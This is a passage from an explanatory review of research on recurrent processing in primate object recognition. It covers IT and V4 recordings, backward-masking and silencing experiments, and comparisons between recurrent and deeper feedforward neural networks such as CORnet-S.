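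This last finding limits what the challenge images can tell us. An image is a "challenge" only relative to a particular network, in this case AlexNet, which was already far from the best when the experiment appeared. Some of the apparent need for loops was a need for more processing steps, which a feedforward network can also have. But even the deeper networks left about three-quarters of the late response unexplained. Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*, a review with Kar as senior author, warn that adding loops does not guarantee a better model either. A recurrent network may be only slightly closer to the brain unless researchers also require it to have the right delays and the right information at each stage of the response.

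### Two phases within the first 120 milliseconds

In Kar's experiment, the early response looks like a single feedforward step, with something else added later. Anthes and colleagues found that even the early part is more complicated. They implanted 16 grids of 64 electrodes in one macaque and 15 grids in another, spread over V1, V4 and IT, to record from all three areas at once. The monkeys looked at 1,000 photographs from 100 categories, each for 250 milliseconds.

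To find out when V4 passes new information to IT, the researchers compared two predictions of IT's activity at a given moment. The first used only IT's own activity a short time earlier, and the second also used V4's activity at that earlier time. If the second prediction is better, V4's earlier activity contained information about IT's later activity that IT's own earlier activity did not. The researchers made this comparison for moments up to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, with delays of 2 to 80 milliseconds between the earlier and later activity.

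V4 activity improved the prediction of IT activity in two separate periods. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 74, and V4 activity at about 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at about 120. To compare the content of the two transfers, Anthes and colleagues examined which photographs produced similar predicted IT responses, and compared this pattern of similarities with those in the layers of an 18-layer feedforward classifier. Predictions from the first period were most like the early layers, which respond to simple patterns, while those from the second were more like the late layers, which are closer to object categories.

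Many studies average IT's activity over a window of about 100 milliseconds and treat the result as the output of the feedforward sweep. Both transfers fall within that window, so the average mixes them. To see how much information this loses, Anthes and colleagues trained several decoders to name the category of a photograph from IT activity. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. One of the decoders, the recurrent decoder, is a small network that takes in activity patterns one at a time and keeps a running memory of them.

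| Decoder | Activity it received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | the best single 10-ms bin | 23.5% |
| Linear | the average from 70 to 170 ms | 24.6% |
| Recurrent | the same average, repeated at every step | 25.4% |
| Recurrent | 20 bins from 50 to 240 ms, in shuffled order during training | 30% |
| Recurrent | the same 20 bins in their true order | 42.5% |

Most of the recurrent decoder's gain depends on having the bins in the right order. Its greater complexity doesn't explain the gain, because it does hardly better than the linear decoder when given only the average (third row). The longer stretch of recording isn't the main reason either (fourth row).

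A decoder trained on shuffled time bins can't learn that a pattern means one thing at 80 milliseconds and another at 150. Its poor score therefore shows that IT's code depends on time, but it doesn't show that the path from each pattern to the next carries information of its own. A set of linear classifiers with separate weights for each bin might recover much of the same advantage. Some parts of IT also start to respond before others, which is another source of timing information. To test whether this explained the result, Anthes and colleagues repeated the analysis with one electrode grid at a time. The time course still beat the average on every grid, with both spikes and field potentials.

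Timing also matters in visual areas before IT. In *Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences*, researchers faded pictures in over half a second or more instead of switching them on, which slowed the first burst of activity enough to examine it in detail. Neurons in V1 and V4 responded in sequences that depended on the picture.

Both transfers that Anthes and colleagues found go forward, from V4 to IT, so they don't demonstrate a loop. They do show that V4 sends different information at 80 milliseconds than at 46. The difference could come from loops in and around V4 or from slower signals that arrive from the eye in the meantime.

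### Cells that change what they respond to

In the parts of IT that respond mainly to faces, the late response differs from the early one more drastically than it would if it only added detail. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from two of these regions, known as face patches, in three macaques. The monkeys saw at least a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds.

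The researchers used AlexNet to describe every picture by 60 feature values, and modelled each cell's response as a weighted sum of them:

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀

The f's are the picture's feature values and the c's are the cell's weights. Together the weights define a direction in the space of possible pictures, which the researchers call the cell's preferred axis. The further along this axis a picture lies, the more the cell fires. If a cell has one fixed code, its axis should be the same whether it is calculated from faces or from other objects, and it should not change over time.

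Between 50 and 100 milliseconds the two axes roughly agreed. Both pointed towards faces, so the cells fired more for pictures that looked more like faces. At about 100 milliseconds the axis for faces changed, in less than 20 milliseconds and at nearly the same time across the population. In 62% of the cells in the first patch, the part of the axis that separates faces from other objects reversed direction. The cells also became sensitive to new features, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin. The axis for other objects did not change after 60 milliseconds.

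Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting a face to identifying whose it is. To test the idea, they reconstructed faces from the cells' activity and checked whether each reconstruction was closest to the right person's face. Early activity gave better results when they used only a few cells, but later activity was better when they used many. This would be expected if the early code repeats a few broad features in every cell and the later one spreads many fine features across them. Reconstruction failed completely when they trained it on early activity and applied it to late activity, or the reverse.

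Other recordings show the same order. According to Dunnhofer and colleagues, early IT responses carry coarse information, such as whether a picture shows a face, and later ones carry identity. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports that human neurons distinguish a face from a place before they distinguish one face from another. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that macaques' face cells encode familiar faces along a different axis from unfamiliar ones, and Shi and colleagues describe this as a late change too.

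The progression also occurs with images other than faces. *Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream recapitulate the visual hierarchy* found that the pictures that most excite an IT neuron early in its response are simpler and have fewer parts than those that most excite it later. The early responses are brief and resemble the early layers of a network, while the later ones are more sustained and resemble deeper layers. On this account, IT responses progress from simple to complex over time, as visual signals also do when they pass from area to area.

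### Does a later response mean a loop?

None of these experiments recorded a signal travelling around a loop. Researchers infer recurrence because the later response seems too late, or too different from the early one, to be part of a single feedforward sweep, but several other mechanisms could also explain it.

Slower feedforward routes are the most serious alternative explanation. Visual signals reach IT along paths that differ in speed and number of synapses, and fine detail tends to arrive after coarse shape. A neuron fed by both a short route and a long one would change its response over time without any loop, perhaps from simple to complex. Kar's finding that IT and V4 start responding to challenge and control images at the same time doesn't exclude this, because the start of the response reflects only the fastest route. The adjusted images are better evidence against it. If responses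 to challenge images were delayed only because those images depend more on fine detail, balancing coarse and fine detail should have removed most of the delay, but it removed about a fifth.

The switch in the face code is harder to explain by slow routes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that different features should reach IT at different times. But late-arriving detail would add new sensitivity to the old, presumably for chairs as well as faces, whereas the old sensitivity reverses, and only when the picture shows a face. Something in the circuit must detect the face before changing how the cells respond. In Shi and colleagues' model, cells that inhibit their neighbours are enough to produce such a reversal. These connections are lateral, so the explanation counts as a very local form of recurrence.

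Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, recorded from three successive stages of face processing in IT. About 30 milliseconds after the first response, neurons at the intermediate stages reduced their responses to normally arranged face parts relative to oddly arranged ones, while neurons at higher stages continued to respond more strongly to the normal arrangement. The standard feedforward models they tested didn't reproduce this pattern, but recurrent models did if their neurons signalled the difference between one stage's input and another stage's prediction of it. A feedforward model with more varied delays might do better than those tested.

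Adaptation could also explain the change. A neuron that has just fired strongly tends to fire less afterwards, so the pattern may change as the cells that responded most at the start quieten, without any recurrent signal. Shi and colleagues tested this with pictures of animal bodies whose heads they had hidden. These pictures excited the face cells more than some faces did, yet the code didn't switch. It did switch for some degraded faces that excited the cells only weakly. Adaptation would produce the opposite result. It also fits poorly with Kar's challenge images, for which IT neurons fire more in the later period.

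Adaptation can also carry over from one picture to the next, since most of these experiments show several pictures a second. Shi and colleagues found the same switch whether they showed faces and objects in separate blocks or mixed together, so this carry-over is unlikely to cause the switch. The two explanations aren't entirely separate. Vahabie, Dehaqani and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid face adaptation distributes representation in inferior-temporal cortex*, point out that when some cells in a recurrent network adapt, they stop inhibiting others, so adaptation can strengthen responses as well as weaken them.

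The monkey's task might also affect late activity in IT. An animal choosing between two objects may start to form its decision while the picture is still on the screen, and some of that activity could appear in IT. Okazawa (2026) reports that the front part of IT takes part in weighing evidence while monkeys sort faces into categories. Late activity in such a task could therefore reflect the decision rather than recognition. To address this, Kar's team recorded while the monkeys only looked at the pictures, and the solution for challenge images still came about 28 milliseconds later. In older recordings from two monkeys that had never learned the task, the delay was about 34 milliseconds, so its cause seems to operate automatically.

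Even if loops are involved, the recordings don't show which ones. The extra 30 milliseconds would be enough time for signals to travel back to V4 or V2, for a signal to arrive from prefrontal cortex, or for a few rounds of processing within IT. The face code switches later in the more advanced of the two patches, so the switch in the earlier patch can't depend on feedback from the more advanced one. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence for local loops, although it doesn't rule out a signal from another area. Dunnhofer and colleagues list prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and part of the thalamus as sources of late input to IT, and cite an experiment in which silencing part of prefrontal cortex weakened mainly the late response.

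Recurrence can also begin early. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* notes that the first 100 milliseconds leave little time for feedback from the top of the ventral stream but enough for local loops. A network that matches IT's early response may therefore be matching a process that is already partly recurrent. If local loops are active by 90 milliseconds, comparing early with late activity underestimates how much recurrence there is.

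### Whether the brain uses what a decoder can read

A decoder shows that information is present in IT, but Hung and colleagues cautioned that the brain needn't rely on IT alone or read it the way their classifier did. This problem is worse for responses that change over time. Kar's team trained a new classifier for every 10-millisecond bin, and the code changed so much between bins that classifiers trained at 110 to 120 milliseconds lost more than half their accuracy on responses after 140 milliseconds. A neuron downstream of IT can't replace its synaptic weights every 10 milliseconds. To use both the early and the late code, the brain would need different neurons to read each one, or a reader with a memory, like the recurrent decoder of Anthes and colleagues, and nobody has shown that it has either.

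This is harder to settle because the monkeys in the experiments of Hung, Anthes and Shi only kept their eyes on a spot. Passive viewing rules out decisions as the source of the late activity, but an animal that isn't asked to recognise anything can't show that it used the information. Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible* says that Shi's team next plans to show viewers ambiguous pictures, such as partial faces and objects that resemble faces, and ask what they see, to find out whether the switch in the code accompanies a change in perception.

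Kar's experiment comes closest to connecting late activity with behaviour, because the solution time depends on the monkeys' accuracy for each picture. The further AlexNet fell short of the monkeys on a picture, the later its solution time in IT tended to be. This gap predicted the solution time better than the object's size, the amount of clutter or whether something hid part of the object. But the correlation was only 0.44, so most of the variation between pictures has some other cause.

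Monkeys also took 12 milliseconds longer to respond to challenge images, and people took 25 milliseconds longer. These differences are in the expected direction but only weakly support a link with the 30-millisecond delay. The two choices appeared 200 milliseconds after the picture, when IT had already solved most pictures of both kinds. Since the monkeys had to wait for the choices anyway, a solution at 145 milliseconds instead of 115 gave them no reason to answer later.

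## Experiments that interrupt recurrent processing

Recordings show what information the late activity in IT carries, but not whether recognition depends on it. To find out, researchers have to stop the late activity and test whether recognition gets worse with only the early response.

It is hard to stop the late activity without disrupting the early response. In people, researchers usually do this by showing a second pattern soon after the picture. In animals, they can also switch off part of the brain with a drug or light.

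### How backward masking works

Backward masking relies on the fact that signals from the second pattern, the mask, follow the same path as signals from the picture, but later. Suppose a macaque sees the mask 50 milliseconds after the picture:

1. The picture's first signals reach V1 at 50 milliseconds and IT at 90.
2. The mask's first signals reach V1 at 100 milliseconds and IT at 140. They stay 50 milliseconds behind, so each area has that long to respond to the picture alone.
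3. Any signal that IT sends back to V1 leaves after 90 milliseconds. By the time it can have much effect, V1 is already responding to the mask.
4. The first sweep therefore gets through, but the longer loops don't get to finish their work on the picture.

The mask delay is the time between when the picture appears and when the mask appears. It determines how much recurrent processing can happen before the mask interrupts it. A delay of 25 milliseconds leaves time for only the fastest local loops, while 150 milliseconds leaves time for signals to go back and forth between areas. Researchers can vary the delay to find out how much processing time a task needs.

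However, a mask interrupts more than recurrent processing. It replaces whatever an area would have been doing at that moment, including responding to fine detail that arrives by slower feedforward routes. It also shortens the response to the picture, so later areas have fewer spikes to average. A drop in accuracy shows that the task needs late activity, but not where that activity comes from. Because a mask affects the whole visual system, it also can't show which area matters.

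### Objects with parts missing or hidden

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2018), Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues used masks to study partly visible objects. They showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles, either whole or with a few randomly chosen parts showing. Each picture stayed on the screen for 25 to 150 milliseconds, then a grey screen or a noise mask replaced it.

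Without a mask, people could often categorize an object even when most of it was hidden. They chose the right category 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Longer exposures improved accuracy only slightly.

The mask reduced accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest delays, but for partial objects it caused a severe drop at delays of up to 100 milliseconds. Short exposure alone doesn't explain the drop, since the unmasked pictures were on the screen for the same lengths of time. Masks had similar effects on objects behind a black surface and on unfamiliar shapes, so the late processing doesn't just rely on memory of how familiar objects look.

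Tang and colleagues then tested whether masks interfere most with recognizing the pictures that the brain takes longest to process. They had recordings from electrodes inside the brains of patients with epilepsy, who had seen partial objects without masks. At one electrode, the response to one partial view of an object peaked at 206 milliseconds, and the response to another view of the same object peaked at 248 milliseconds. The researchers showed 650 of these pictures to 33 other people, with masks at various delays, and scored each picture from 0 (the mask had no effect) to 0.8 (the mask reduced people to guessing). The view with the earlier peak scored 0.03, and the view with the later peak scored 0.20.

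Across all pictures from the category that each electrode responded to most, peak time and masking score had a correlation of 0.37 after controlling for picture difficulty. Differences in timing therefore account for only about 14% of the variation in masking. The true relationship may be stronger, because each peak time came from a single showing of a picture, and the masking scores came from people other than the patients.

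Tang and colleagues also used an artificial network to test whether interrupting a loop could produce this kind of loss. They added a loop to a late layer of AlexNet, so that over many steps the layer's activity moved towards the stored pattern for one of the whole objects. The network classified 58% of partial objects correctly when a mask arrived after 256 steps, but only 37% when it arrived after two. A step in the model has no fixed length in milliseconds, so the comparison with people is only qualitative.

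Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to study how people recognize partly hidden objects. Fifteen people saw pictures of a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle, with black circles covering none, 60% or 80% of the object. Each picture appeared for 34 milliseconds. In half the trials, a mask followed 17 milliseconds after the picture disappeared, so the mask delay, counted from when the picture appeared, was 51 milliseconds.

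Without a mask, a decoder could first distinguish fully visible objects at 79 milliseconds, and did so best at 139. For objects that were 60% hidden, these times were 123 and 199 milliseconds. This delay is longer than the 30 milliseconds Kar's team found for challenge images, but it isn't unusual for partly hidden objects. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reports delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds across a range of earlier experiments.

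The mask made no significant difference to decoding when the object was fully visible. When 60% of the object was hidden, the mask removed the late peak, with a significant drop between 185 and 237 milliseconds. Decoding then never rose reliably above chance. In a separate test with 16 people, the mask made them worse at naming partly hidden objects but not fully visible ones.

The brain can still hold information about an object when a decoder can't identify it from MEG. When 80% of the object was hidden, the decoder failed even without a mask, yet people still named the object more often than chance. The naming test is therefore the better evidence that the late activity was useful.

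Rajaei and colleagues also built a network with loops in each layer. It needed 13 rounds of recurrent processing to match people on objects that were 60% hidden, and 43 rounds on objects that were 80% hidden. If the brain works similarly, the amount of processing depends on the picture, unlike in a classifier that does the same amount for every picture. But the experiment does not show how many rounds the brain uses.

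### What a mask changes in the brain

Masks can also affect the recognition of objects in plain view. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) showed people 24 objects on natural backgrounds. The mask, a rapid series of textures, began either 17 or 600 milliseconds after the picture disappeared. The comparison trials used the late mask rather than no mask, so the trials differed only in when the mask began.

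In a task with two possible answers, people answered correctly about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one. In a second task, they had to notice when a picture repeated, and the early mask reduced their d′ from 4.5 to 2.0.

The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 31 people to find out when the mask made a difference, and scanned 27 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, to find out where. From 110 to 560 milliseconds after the picture appeared, they could identify the object from the EEG more accurately with the late mask than with the early one, though the difference was modest. A decoder trained on one condition did much worse on the other from 120 milliseconds onwards, so the early mask had changed the pattern of activity as well as weakening it.

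Xie and colleagues concentrated on early visual cortex (V1, V2 and V3 together) and lateral occipital cortex, a region of the human brain that responds to objects and roughly corresponds to monkey IT. The early mask made objects harder to decode in both. By matching the patterns in the scans with those in the EEG, the researchers estimated when each region was affected:

| Region | Largest effects of the mask | Features affected |
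| --- | --- | --- |
| Early visual cortex | about 100 ms | simple to intermediate |
| Lateral occipital cortex | about 175 and 300 ms | intermediate to complex |

The last column comes from a comparison with the eight layers of AlexNet. Activity in lateral occipital cortex was most like the network's fourth layer with the early mask and most like its eighth with the late mask. This suggests that the first sweep produces features of intermediate complexity, which later processing turns into something closer to object categories. Anthes and colleagues found a similar order in monkeys.

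The shift is less certain than the jump from layer four to layer eight suggests. It was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but in the early-mask condition the 95% confidence interval for the best-matching layer ran from the fourth to the eighth. The experiment also cannot distinguish new features from stronger responses to existing ones. Attention could produce stronger responses, and Xie and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of the effect at 300 milliseconds.

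The effect at 100 milliseconds doesn't show when recurrence starts. A mask can't affect the cortex until its own signals arrive there, so it wouldn't interrupt any recurrent loop that finishes before then.

The early mask also made the activity less stable. A decoder trained at one moment worked over a narrower range of other moments than it did with the late mask, which suggests that later processing helps to stabilize the representation of the object. A more stable representation would be easier for downstream neurons to read.

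### Whether a mask leaves the first sweep intact

All these conclusions assume that the mask doesn't damage the first sweep, and not everyone accepts this. Rajaei and colleagues discuss an explanation of masking by Breitmeyer and Ganz that involves no loops. In it, the mask's coarse features travel along a fast route and catch up with the picture's fine detail, which travels along a slow one. Macknik and Martinez-Conde instead attribute masking to lateral inhibition, in which neurons that respond to the mask suppress neighbours that respond to the picture. This involves local recurrence, but not feedback from higher areas.

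Rajaei and colleagues reply that a mask that damaged the first sweep should also have impaired the recognition of fully visible objects, and theirs didn't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a viewer who loses some of the signal from a whole camel can still recognise it from its hump, neck or legs. When black circles cover 60% of the animal, the viewer has less information to spare. The same damage to the first sweep could therefore impair recognition of the covered camel without noticeably affecting recognition of the whole one.

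The timing of the masks is a better reply to the objection that they disrupt feedforward processing. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014), an earlier paper on partly visible objects, says that masks can do this, but at much shorter delays than those in its own experiments. In the results of Tang and colleagues, masks at the shortest delays also impaired recognition of whole objects, so the losses at those delays are ambiguous. Disrupted feedforward processing is a harder explanation to defend for the losses for partial objects at delays of 75 and 100 milliseconds, and for the finding that, among equally difficult pictures, masks impair recognition more for those with later neural responses.

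Xie and colleagues argue that an early mask doesn't simply make the brain's signals noisier, because they could still decode objects well within the early-mask condition. Decoding failed mainly when they trained a decoder on one condition and tested it on the other, as one would expect if the pattern of the signals had changed.

These replies make it likely that people need late activity to recognise partly hidden objects. That activity could still come from slow feedforward signals, because a mask would cut those off too.

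### Silencing part of the brain

Loops are hard to isolate because feedforward, local and feedback activity normally occur together, as *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* points out. Researchers have tried to separate them by cooling higher areas until they stop working, which removes their feedback, or by silencing the cortex to see what the thalamus supplies alone.

Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Needed by the Primate Ventral Stream*, silenced ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region beyond the ventral stream on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe. This region exchanges signals with inferior temporal cortex (IT), but the direct route from the eye to IT doesn't pass through it. If silencing it changes how IT responds to a picture, that response must depend partly on signals fed back from beyond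 IT.

The researchers inactivated parts of this region with a drug and recorded from IT while monkeys identified objects. The information in IT deteriorated mainly from about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The monkeys also became less accurate on pictures whose objects normally become identifiable from IT activity late, and the drop in accuracy was consistent with the loss in IT. Both their choices and their IT activity became more like the outputs and activity of feedforward networks.

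This is the most direct evidence that feedback helps monkeys recognise objects within a single glance. Prefrontal feedback probably doesn't explain the whole delay that Kar's team measured in 2019. IT had already solved half of the challenge images by 145 milliseconds, before the loss of prefrontal input had much effect, so faster loops or slower feedforward signals must cause part of the delay.

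*Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* reports recordings from monkeys that had to tell shapes apart, some of them partly hidden. Neurons in ventrolateral prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to the partly hidden shapes, while neurons in V4 responded more strongly to the fully visible ones. Many V4 neurons had two bursts of activity, the second of which came after the prefrontal neurons had started to respond. This second burst distinguished the partly hidden shapes better than the first. A model in which prefrontal neurons send signals back to V4 reproduced this pattern.

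The usual objection to silencing experiments is that switching off one brain area can disturb others that depend on it, even distant ones. A monkey with part of its prefrontal cortex silenced might pay less attention, forget the picture or choose badly, even if its vision is normal. But a general loss of attention should affect easy pictures as much as late-solved ones, and a problem with choosing wouldn't explain why the information in IT got worse.

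Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation. In *Multiscale chemogenetic dissection of fronto-temporal top-down regulation for object memory in primates*, two monkeys had to remember an object for either 0.3 seconds or several seconds while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. With the longer wait, activity rose in the front of the temporal lobe and in orbitofrontal cortex, but rose relatively little in lateral prefrontal cortex, another part of the frontal lobe.

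It is still uncertain whether prefrontal cortex sends signals directly to IT or affects it through V4 or the thalamus. Either route would count as recurrence, but the circuits would be different.

Drugs act for too long to remove a single phase of a response, but in mice researchers can do this with optogenetics. They give selected neurons a light-sensitive protein, then use a flash of light to switch an area off at a chosen moment. Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) used optogenetics in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice* to study how mice separate a figure from its background. V1 neurons fire more for a figure than for the background, but only in a late phase of the response. According to the standard models, connections within V1 first pick out the figure's edges, and feedback from higher areas then fills in its interior.

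When the researchers silenced the late phase of V1's response, the mice could no longer separate figure from background, though the effect depended on the kind of figure. According to *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice*, mice with V1 briefly silenced could still detect a figure that stood out by its contrast against a plain background, but not one with the same texture as its surroundings, oriented differently. The light used for silencing didn't affect accuracy in mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, so the light itself didn't cause the impairment.

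Silencing V1 late also stops the signals it would have sent forward at that time, so this result alone doesn't demonstrate a loop. Kirchberger and colleagues therefore silenced the higher visual areas too, which weakened V1's extra response to figures, so part of that response must depend on feedback. Another part depends on local circuits. A figure activates VIP cells, a type of inhibitory cell, while a second inhibitory type becomes less active, allowing V1's excitatory neurons to fire more. Silencing the VIP cells also reduced the extra response.

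It isn't clear how far this applies to primates. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* tested mice on figures that moved in the opposite direction to their background. The mice did badly and resorted to memorising individual textures, while people, macaques and mouse lemurs could pick out the figures whatever their texture. Monkeys show the same late increase in V1's response to figures, but mice may use it differently.

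### Which tasks suffer most

Recognising a whole object against a plain background is the task most robust to interruption, and also the one closest to what a single-image classifier does. A mask hardly affects it except at the shortest delays. In mice, detecting a figure that stands out by its contrast is similarly robust.

The losses are larger when the viewer has to work out what belongs to the object, which can happen because parts of it are missing or hidden, or because the background has similar features. In *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, sixty people saw fully visible objects on backgrounds that varied in complexity, and masks reduced their accuracy more when the background was more complex. This would help explain why masks impaired recognition for Xie's viewers, who saw every object in a natural scene.

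Even simple tasks may use some late activity. In Kukovska, Wilmes and colleagues' *Stimulating PV cells at nonsilencing levels* (2025), mice had to distinguish striped patterns, which were at right angles to each other in the easy version. The researchers used light to activate PV cells, which inhibit their neighbours, but too weakly to silence V1. The mice did worse at the task when this extra inhibition came late in V1's response, and better when it came early.

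Most of the losses in accuracy are also partial. With a mask 17 milliseconds after the picture, Xie's viewers still got about 80% of answers right, and the monkeys without part of their prefrontal cortex had trouble mainly with the late-solved pictures. Only the mice looking for a figure with the same texture as its background failed outright. In the other tasks, the first sweep and any accompanying fast loops provide a usable answer, and later processing makes it more reliable.

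## Recurrent networks compared with deeper feedforward networks

Masking and silencing experiments show that people and monkeys need late activity to recognise difficult pictures reliably. A brain could produce that activity with loops, but adding layers to a feedforward network may have the same effect. Researchers can compare the two approaches by training one artificial network with loops and another without on the same pictures, though it is hard to decide what else the networks should have in common. If both have the same number of weights, the network with loops tends to perform better, but it also does more computation.

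### A layer with loops, and the same layer unrolled

In an ordinary classifier, a layer's only input is the layer below. A recurrent layer can have two more inputs, both from one step earlier:

hₙ(t) = φ( Bₙ ∗ hₙ₋₁(t) + Lₙ ∗ hₙ(t−1) + Fₙ ∗ hₙ₊₁(t−1) + bₙ )

Here hₙ(t) is the set of maps that layer n produces at step t, and ∗ means applying filters at every position. The feedforward filters Bₙ apply to the output of the layer below, the lateral filters Lₙ to the layer's own previous output, and the feedback filters Fₙ to the previous output of the layer above. The bₙ are constants, and φ replaces negative totals with zero. At the first step there is no previous output, so the lateral and feedback terms are zero and the layer works like an ordinary feedforward layer. *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses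 this rule without the feedback term.

Suppose a single layer with lateral filters looks at a still picture x for three steps:

h(1) = φ(B ∗ x + b)

h(2) = φ(B ∗ x + L ∗ h(1) + b)

h(3) = φ(B ∗ x + L ∗ h(2) + b)

An engineer could build h(1), h(2) and h(3) as three separate layers instead of the same units at different times, connecting the picture to each layer and giving the second and third identical copies of L. Signals would then travel only forwards. This is called unrolling, and it turns the recurrent network into a feedforward network with shared weights. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that it works for any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps. This includes networks with feedback, because a signal from a late layer at step 1 to an early layer at step 2 also travels forwards in the unrolled network.

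Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, started from the other end. They noticed that a successful kind of feedforward network already looks like an unrolled loop. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block of layers computes a correction K and adds it to the block's input:

h(t) = h(t−1) + K(h(t−1))

In this formula, t counts blocks. If all the blocks have the same weights, t can also count the steps of one block that keeps receiving its own output. An ordinary ResNet has different weights in every block, so it can compute every function the looping version can, and more.

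To test how much this extra freedom helps, Liao and Poggio forced the blocks to share weights and trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures only 32 pixels wide. The networks kept most of their accuracy. A network with two recurrent layers connected in both directions beat ResNets that had more parameters and did not share weights.

They conjecture that very deep networks work well because they imitate recurrent processing, which would explain how a ventral stream of about half a dozen areas can rival a network with hundreds of layers. However, the timing fits this idea poorly. They estimate that one step corresponds to 20 to 50 milliseconds in the brain, so the ten steps of their main networks would take 200 to 500 milliseconds. In the recordings by Kar's team, IT had solved half of even the challenge images by 145 milliseconds, so cortex would need faster or fewer steps.

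### What extra steps cost

The second layer of the example classifier near the start has filters 3 pixels wide, 64 input maps, 64 output maps and 50,176 positions. It has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, leaving out the constants, and takes 3.7 billion FLOPs. Adding lateral filters of the same size doubles the number of weights to 73,728.

The first step still takes 3.7 billion FLOPs, because there is no earlier activity for the lateral filters to process. Every later step takes 7.4 billion, half for the lateral filters and half for the feedforward filters, which have to run again if the layer below is also recurrent and has changed its output. After T steps, the layer has used (2T − 1) × 3.7 billion FLOPs.

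| Steps | FLOPs (billions) | Weights with loops | Weights if each step has its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11.1 | 73,728 | 110,592 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 73,728 | 258,048 |
| 8 | 55.5 | 73,728 | 552,960 |

A recurrent network can therefore perform 15 times as much computation as the plain layer with only twice as many weights. If the layer reads a still picture directly, a program can compute the feedforward part once and reuse the result, which reduces the total for eight steps to 29.6 billion FLOPs.

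The number of units also matters when a network has to be built from physical parts. This layer has 3.2 million units, and eight copies would have 25.7 million. The extra units make little difference to a computer running a trained network, because it can reuse the same memory for each layer in turn, but an animal would need eight times as many neurons.

The size of a network can mean its number of weights, units or operations, and adding loops changes the ratios among them. Much of the disagreement about recurrence comes from researchers holding different measures constant when they compare networks.

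### Networks with the same number of weights

Spoerer's team compared a small seven-layer network with larger versions made by widening its filters, adding feature maps, doubling the number of layers or adding lateral recurrent connections. The recurrent version ran for eight steps and averaged its outputs over them to give its answer. They trained every version on ImageNet and on ecoset, an image set with 565 categories chosen to be closer to everyday vision.

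| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet (% correct) | ecoset (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 11.0 | 58.4 | 64.3 |
| Wider filters | 39.8 | 56.5 | 62.8 |
| More maps | 40.0 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| Twice as many layers | 28.9 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Lateral loops | 28.9 | 64.4 | 70.0 |

The recurrent network beat the deeper one by 1.7 points on ImageNet and 1.6 on ecoset. But it ran its layers eight times to reach these scores, while the deeper network ran its 14 layers once.

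Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, made a similar comparison of human brain activity. They used MEG to follow several regions of the ventral stream through the first 300 milliseconds of the response. Distinctions between categories emerged in sequence and spread in both directions along the stream. Granger causality, a test like the one Anthes and colleagues used on V4 and IT, also suggested that information flowed both ways.

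Recurrent networks reproduced these changes clearly better than feedforward networks with the same number of parameters. Kietzmann and colleagues then disabled connections in the trained recurrent networks, a method they call virtual cooling after the cooling experiments on real cortex. The results confirmed that both lateral and feedback connections contributed to the match. This is good evidence that recurrent connections help a model follow the time course of human vision, but weaker evidence that recognition needs them, because the study compared the networks on their resemblance to brain activity, not their accuracy.

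*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) introduced CORnet-S, a network meant to be both accurate and brain-like. It has four parts, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. The V1 part is feedforward. Each of the others feeds its output back into itself, making two passes in V2 and IT and four in V4. No signals return from a later part to an earlier one. CORnet-S classified 73.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, more than similarly compact networks.

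CORnet-S also ranked first in 2019 on Brain-Score, which averages four measures. Two are how well a network predicts the responses of neurons in V4 and IT, and a third is how well it predicts which pictures people get wrong. The fourth compares the network's object solution times with those of monkey IT. Recurrent networks have an advantage on this measure by design, since an ordinary feedforward network gives one answer and has no solution time. When Kubilius and colleagues varied the design of CORnet-S, recurrence was the main factor that predicted both Brain-Score and ImageNet accuracy.

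Kubilius and colleagues call CORnet-S shallow because they count only the layers on its longest feedforward path, but a signal makes a total of eight passes through the V2, V4 and IT circuits before the network produces its output. They drew on ResNets for the design and describe CORnet-S as a way to turn very deep feedforward networks into a shallow recurrent one. Its success therefore shows that a compact network can replace a deep one, but not that it performs a different kind of computation.

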